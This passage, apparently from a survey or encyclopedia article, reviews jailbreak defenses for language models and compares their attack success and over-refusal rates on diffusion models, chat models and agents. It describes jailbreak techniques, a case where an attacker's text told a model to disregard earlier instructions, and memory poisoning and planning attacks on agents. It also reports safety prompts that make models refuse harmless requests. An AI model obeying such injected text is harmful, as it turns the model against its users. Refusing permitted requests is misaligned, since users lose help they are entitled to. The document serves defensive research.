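Most chatbots write their answers one token after another, but a diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, often many at a time. *Beyond the Prompt* tested the reminder on three such models with nine sets of attacks, including some that exploit this way of generating text. The table shows the average ASR, the ASR for DIJA (one of the attacks specific to diffusion models) and the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Each cell gives the rate without the reminder, then the rate with it.

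| Model | Average ASR | DIJA | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 63.29% → 28.41% | 97.14% → 94.86% | 12.22% → 20.56% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 61.05% → 26.62% | 97.14% → 95.43% | 10.00% → 20.56% |
| Dream-7B | 44.27% → 13.86% | 94.29% → 89.14% | 28.33% → 27.49% |

The reminder's averages are good for a text written for ChatGPT in 2023. On all three models, it had a lower average ASR than RPO and DiffuGuard, a defense designed specifically for diffusion models. But it hardly affected DIJA, so the average is a poor guide to its protection against an attacker who knows what kind of model is behind a chatbot and would choose the attack that works.

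Other tests found similarly uneven protection. In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), attack success rates on LLaDA-1.5 with the reminder ranged from 0% to about 91%, depending on the attack. *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (2026) reported that on one benchmark, a newer attack on three diffusion models still succeeded about 70% of the time with the reminder, and that on another, it succeeded more often with the reminder than without it.

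None of these results comes from an attack tuned against the reminder. *Beyond the Prompt* includes an adaptive test, but only of its own detector. The diffusion-specific attacks exploit the way the models generate text, and they got past the reminder without being adapted to it.

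## Later prompt-level defenses and the cost of refusing harmless requests

Researchers have used the self-reminder mainly as a baseline for newer methods, as in *Beyond the Prompt* and the study by Yin and colleagues. Some have also reused the reminder's text or the attack prompts from the 2023 study. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* cites the 2023 paper alongside work on RPO and similar methods.

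These are documented cases of influence. A similar design is weaker evidence, because adding safety text to a prompt is an obvious thing to try. Companies did it too, and Meta and Mistral AI each wrote an official safety prompt for their open models. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) studied those prompts in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* and did not cite the self-reminder paper in their main text. Two of the methods described below appeared in October and November 2023, shortly before the self-reminder paper's journal publication, although a preprint also existed. The designs may be similar only because several groups were working on the same problem.

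### What the later methods change

In-Context Defense (ICD) replaces the instruction with examples. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) describes a prompt of the form [*x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*ₖ, *y*ₖ, *x*], in which each *x*ᵢ is a harmful request, each *y*ᵢ is a refusal, and the final *x* is the user's message. The refusals are easy to collect because a safety-trained model will usually refuse direct harmful requests. The method relies on language models' tendency to continue patterns in their input. The paper also presents a jailbreak that exploits this tendency with examples of compliance.

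Goal Prioritization tells the model that safety ranks above helpfulness, whereas the self-reminder asks for a responsible answer without mentioning that this could conflict with what the user wants. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the method lowered the attack success rate on ChatGPT from 66.4% to 3.6%. The self-reminder study began with a similar rate, 67.21%, but used different attacks, so the two reductions do not show which method is better.

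Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama2-13B to follow the ranking, which cut its ASR from 71.0% to 6.6%. Training on data without jailbreaks still halved the ASR. They concluded that stronger models, because they follow instructions better, are both at greater risk from jailbreaks and easier to steer toward safety.

Intention Analysis has the model identify what the user is trying to achieve before it answers. In the first stage, an instruction to identify the intention precedes the user's message. In the second, the model receives the whole first exchange and an instruction to give a final response that follows its safety policy. *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (2024) attributes the protection to a weaker tendency to follow the jailbreak prompt. Unlike the hand-written self-reminder, this method gives the model its own analysis of the request to work from, but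 it requires a second pass.

However, the analysis is a response to the attacker's text, so a jailbreak can interfere with it. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) found that Intention Analysis defended about as well as the paper's own method, or slightly better, but did poorly against complex jailbreak prompts, including those from the automated attack AutoDAN. In one failure, the model followed an instruction in the attacker's text to disregard the earlier instructions.

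Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) searches for a defensive suffix, a string of tokens placed after the user's message. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite their reminder in English, but RPO uses gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would affect the model's output. The suffix need not read like a sentence. In *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024), the search ran for 500 steps on Llama-2-7B-chat, using 25 harmful instructions and one high-end graphics processor. The search requires access to a model's weights, but anyone can add the finished suffix to another model's input. Adaptive attacks later broke RPO, as the previous section described.

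### Why safety prompts also block harmless requests

A safety prompt might help a model recognize harmful requests, or it might make the model more likely to refuse requests it already recognizes as harmful. Zheng and colleagues tested these explanations on eight open chat models, each with about seven billion parameters. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, generated in pairs that shared a verb. One pair was about disposing of evidence after a crime and disposing of recyclable materials. The two groups also had similar lengths, so a model could not separate them by format.

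The researchers then examined the models' hidden states, the numbers that represent an input inside the model, at the last token before the answer. On a two-dimensional plot, a straight line largely separated the harmful questions from the harmless ones even without a safety prompt. Adding a safety prompt moved both groups in similar directions, usually toward the area where the model refused more often, but did not noticeably improve the separation.

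Adding Meta's official Llama-2 safety prompt reduced the average share of harmful questions that the models answered from 37.0% to 5.4%, but raised the average share of harmless questions that they refused from 1.4% to 7.9%. Llama-2-chat had the worst trade-off. The prompt raised its refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%, and the test could not show any improvement in safety because the model had answered none of the harmful questions even without the prompt.

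The study didn't include the self-reminder, and it used small models from 2023. But it offers a simple explanation for why a fixed safety text can cause over-refusal: the text makes a model more likely to refuse in general, so the model also refuses harmless requests that it was already close to refusing.

Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the safety prompt to treat the two groups differently. Their method, directed representation optimization (DRO), begins with an ordinary safety prompt and converts it into vectors that training can adjust, while the model's own weights stay fixed. A refusal score estimates from the hidden state how likely the model is to refuse. If *d* is the change in that score from the original prompt to the adjusted one, the main part of the training loss for each question is

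−*l* log σ(*d*) − (1 − *l*) log(1 − σ(*d*)),

where *l* is 1 for a harmful question and 0 for a harmless one, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. To reduce this loss, training must raise the refusal score for harmful questions and lower it for harmless ones. A second term helps the model keep the two groups distinguishable, and a third limits other changes to the hidden state. Without the third term, the models gave noticeably worse answers to ordinary instructions.

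On AdvBench, a set of direct harmful instructions, DRO reduced average compliance from 10.3% with the Llama-2 safety prompt to 1.4%. It also reduced average refusals of new harmless questions from 7.1% to 2.0%. When the researchers added jailbreak suffixes to the AdvBench requests, compliance was 54.1% with no safety prompt, 13.3% with the Llama-2 prompt and 3.1% after DRO. An automated attack on Llama-2-chat had produced the suffixes, and the researchers reused them unchanged on every model.

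DRO shows that protection can improve without more refusals of harmless requests, but it loses much of the self-reminder's convenience. It uses trained vectors, which a company cannot supply to a model that accepts only text from it. The company also cannot copy the improvement into a normal prompt, because when Zheng and colleagues translated the vectors back into words, they got almost exactly the text they had started with.

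### Protection and over-refusal side by side

Mia, Wu and colleagues compared the self-reminder with 15 other defenses in *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (September 2026). For the jailbreak test, they applied nine kinds of attack to 50 harmful instructions and sent the resulting prompts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured over-refusal on the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, counting both full and partial refusals. They also ran the over-refusal test on Qwen3.5-4B, a newer and smaller model.

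| Defense | Average jailbreak ASR, Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless prompts refused, Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless prompts refused, Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.00% | 8.0% | 2.4% |
| Self-reminder | 6.44% | 22.0% | 4.8% |
| In-Context Defense | 20.22% | 7.2% | 7.6% |
| RPO | 10.00% | 57.2% | 16.0% |
| Goal Prioritization | 6.22% | 17.6% | 7.2% |
| Intention Analysis | 4.22% | 32.4% | 23.2% |

The self-reminder performed well compared with newer defenses. It stopped more attacks than ICD or RPO and nearly as many as Goal Prioritization, with 29 of 450 attempts succeeding (6.44%) versus 28 (6.22%). Intention Analysis let through 19, but it refused about a third of the harmless prompts. It also stopped every AutoDAN attack, although *Reactivating Alignment* reported weakness against AutoDAN on a model of the same name. The two studies may have used different versions of the method or the attack.

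The self-reminder again protected better against some attacks than others, which its average doesn't show. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR was still 20% for AutoDAN and 18% for an attack that disguises requests as code, but 0% for four of the other seven attacks. Two of those four had hardly ever worked even without a defense.

Mia and colleagues report no attacks adapted to each defense and list adaptive adversaries as a subject for further research. Their ranking therefore shows only how the defenses handle known attacks. Intention Analysis, for example, might not remain ahead if attackers designed their prompts to corrupt the analysis.

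The self-reminder made Llama-3.1-8B refuse many more harmless prompts, 55 instead of 20. Refusals on Qwen3.5-4B doubled, but only from 6 to 12. XSTest also contains 200 harmful prompts, which are plain requests without jailbreaks and give an idea of how much the reminder helps when nobody is attacking. It lowered the attack success rate on these prompts from 2.51% to 2.01% on Llama, or by about one prompt, and from 3.67% to 1.01% on Qwen, or by about five.

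The reminder looks like a poor choice for Llama-3.1-8B if most users are honest, but a much better one if jailbreaks are common. The tradeoff seems better for Qwen3.5-4B, but the nine-attack test included only Llama, so there is no comparable figure for how well the reminder protects Qwen.

Refusal counts also don't measure the quality of the answers. On Qwen, an automatic judge's average score for relevance, quality and helpfulness on the harmless prompts rose from 76.35% to 81.62% with the reminder, the highest of any defense, even though refusals doubled. On Llama, it fell from 76.00% to 75.27%. Xie and colleagues had seen the reminder replace practical detail with warnings on GPT-3.5, but the judge's scores suggest this didn't happen on Qwen.

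Two other defenses in the comparison show why a low attack success rate means little without an over-refusal test. Prompt Guard stopped every jailbreak and every harmful XSTest prompt, but in this setup it also rejected all 250 harmless ones. Robust Aligned also rejected every XSTest prompt, harmful or harmless, and still let through 6.67% of the jailbreaks.

### Safe answers from compromised agents

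A chatbot usually produces only an answer, so a defense only has to make that answer safe. An agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, also makes plans, stores information and takes actions before it answers. Mia and colleagues tested whether these earlier steps were also safe when the final answer was safe. They used Llama-3.1-8B for the final answers and Qwen3.5-4B to choose tools.

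One of their attacks, MINJA, plants harmful material in an agent's memory. The self-reminder lowered the attack success rate, measured on final answers, from 17.31% to 5.77%. But the rate of unsafe memory stayed at about 93%, and the agent retrieved the planted material every time, with or without the reminder. The defense would look effective to anyone who checked only the answers, even though the memory could still affect later tasks.

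Another attack, TRACE, targets planning. It raised the rate of unsafe planning from 26.00% to 91.49%, but the ASR on final answers was only 11.54%, slightly lower than without any attack. With the reminder, unsafe planning was still 89.36%, and the final ASR did not change. The reminder did somewhat better against AgenticRed, an attack that evolves jailbreak prompts automatically. It lowered the final ASR from 25.00% to 19.23%, but again did not make the plans safer.

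These final success rates are imprecise because they appear to come from a test of 52 requests, so the improvement against MINJA amounts to six answers. The unsafe memory and planning rates are harder to dismiss because they stayed near 90% under every defense in those two tests. Self-Eval had the best final results, with an ASR of 0% against all three attacks, but it left memory unsafe in 95.65% of cases under MINJA and planning unsafe in 93.62% under TRACE.

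The self-reminder was designed without instructions on what an agent should remember or plan. A reminder written for agents might do better, but it still couldn't check who wrote an entry in memory or block an action. Mia and colleagues recommend separate controls for these tasks, such as recording where stored information came from and requiring authorization before risky tool use.

### Choosing a reminder for each request

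Weng and colleagues built Sentinel, a system that uses signals inside the model to select which reminder, if any, to add to each request, instead of adding the same words every time.

The signals come from two parts of each layer of a language model. The attention part brings in information from elsewhere in the text, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes the result. Weng and colleagues compared 18 pairs of models, each made up of a raw language model and the assistant trained from it. Simple classifiers could already detect harmful requests from the raw models' attention output, and the assistant training did not systematically improve detection. But the training strengthened the MLPs' push toward refusal on harmful requests in all 18 pairs. This agrees with Zheng and colleagues' finding that a model can recognize harm without refusing.

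Sentinel measures both parts after the model has read a request but before it writes the first word:

- The perception score is based on how strongly the attention output indicates harm.
- The decision score is based on how much the MLPs raise the likelihood of opening words such as "sorry" or "cannot" relative to words such as "sure" or "here".

A classifier uses these measurements to predict whether the request is harmful and whether the model will refuse it. Sentinel then adds a safety reminder, a helpfulness reminder, a balanced reminder that combines the two, or nothing. It would normally add the safety reminder to a harmful request that the model seems about to answer, and the helpfulness reminder to a harmless one that the model seems about to refuse.

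Weng and colleagues compared Sentinel with several fixed texts in the eight-model experiment described in the first section. The last column of the table covers harmless requests that the same model had refused without a reminder.

| Text added | Jailbreak ASR | Ordinary requests refused | Previously refused harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.97% | 0.00% | 88.73% |
| Self-reminder | 41.03% | 0.13% | 83.64% |
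| In-Context Defense | 50.03% | 0.80% | 72.59% |
| Safety reminder on every request | 30.45% | 2.90% | 85.24% |
| Helpfulness reminder on every request | 68.22% | 0.00% | 59.95% |
| Sentinel | 35.17% | 0.13% | 55.72% |

Sentinel did better than the self-reminder against jailbreaks and much better on the previously refused requests. The fixed safety reminder stopped more jailbreaks than either, but it barely reduced unnecessary refusals. The results support matching the reminder to the request. Both signals contributed, since a version of Sentinel that used only the perception score refused 74.32% of the previously refused requests, and one that used only the decision score refused 67.47%.

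At first sight, the last column seems to contradict Mia and colleagues. They found that the self-reminder increased over-refusal, while here refusals fell from 88.73% to 83.64%. The difference comes from how each group chose its requests. Weng and colleagues selected requests that the model had already refused, so a reminder could leave those refusals in place or remove some of them. It could not cause new ones, because the set contained no requests that the model had previously answered. (The rate without a reminder is below 100%, probably because models do not always respond the same way twice.)

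Mia and colleagues used all 250 harmless XSTest prompts. Llama-3.1-8B answered 230 of them without a reminder and 195 with it, so the reminder must have caused at least 35 new refusals. A test limited to the 20 prompts that the model refused without the reminder would have missed all of these new refusals. Both studies could be right if the reminder led the model to answer a few of those 20 prompts but refuse a larger number of the others.

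The column for ordinary requests doesn't fill this gap, because its requests come from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions, few of which a model would be likely to refuse. The self-reminder's 0.13% is one refusal in 751 requests. Weng and colleagues also collected harmless requests that looked suspicious but that the models had answered. Such a set could reveal new refusals, but their main comparison leaves it out.

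Similarly, the jailbreak column includes only attacks that had already succeeded. This is why the self-reminder's ASR is higher here (41.03%) than in the comparison by Mia and colleagues (6.44%), where most attacks failed even without a defense.

Sentinel's advantage may also shrink against unfamiliar attacks. Weng and colleagues made sure that no underlying request appeared, in any version, in both the training and test data, but the jailbreaks in both came from the same four attack methods. They did not test attacks designed to mislead the two scores. Sentinel also needs a classifier trained for each model and access to the model's internal computations. A company that uses a model through an API could therefore add the self-reminder itself but would depend on the provider to offer something like Sentinel.
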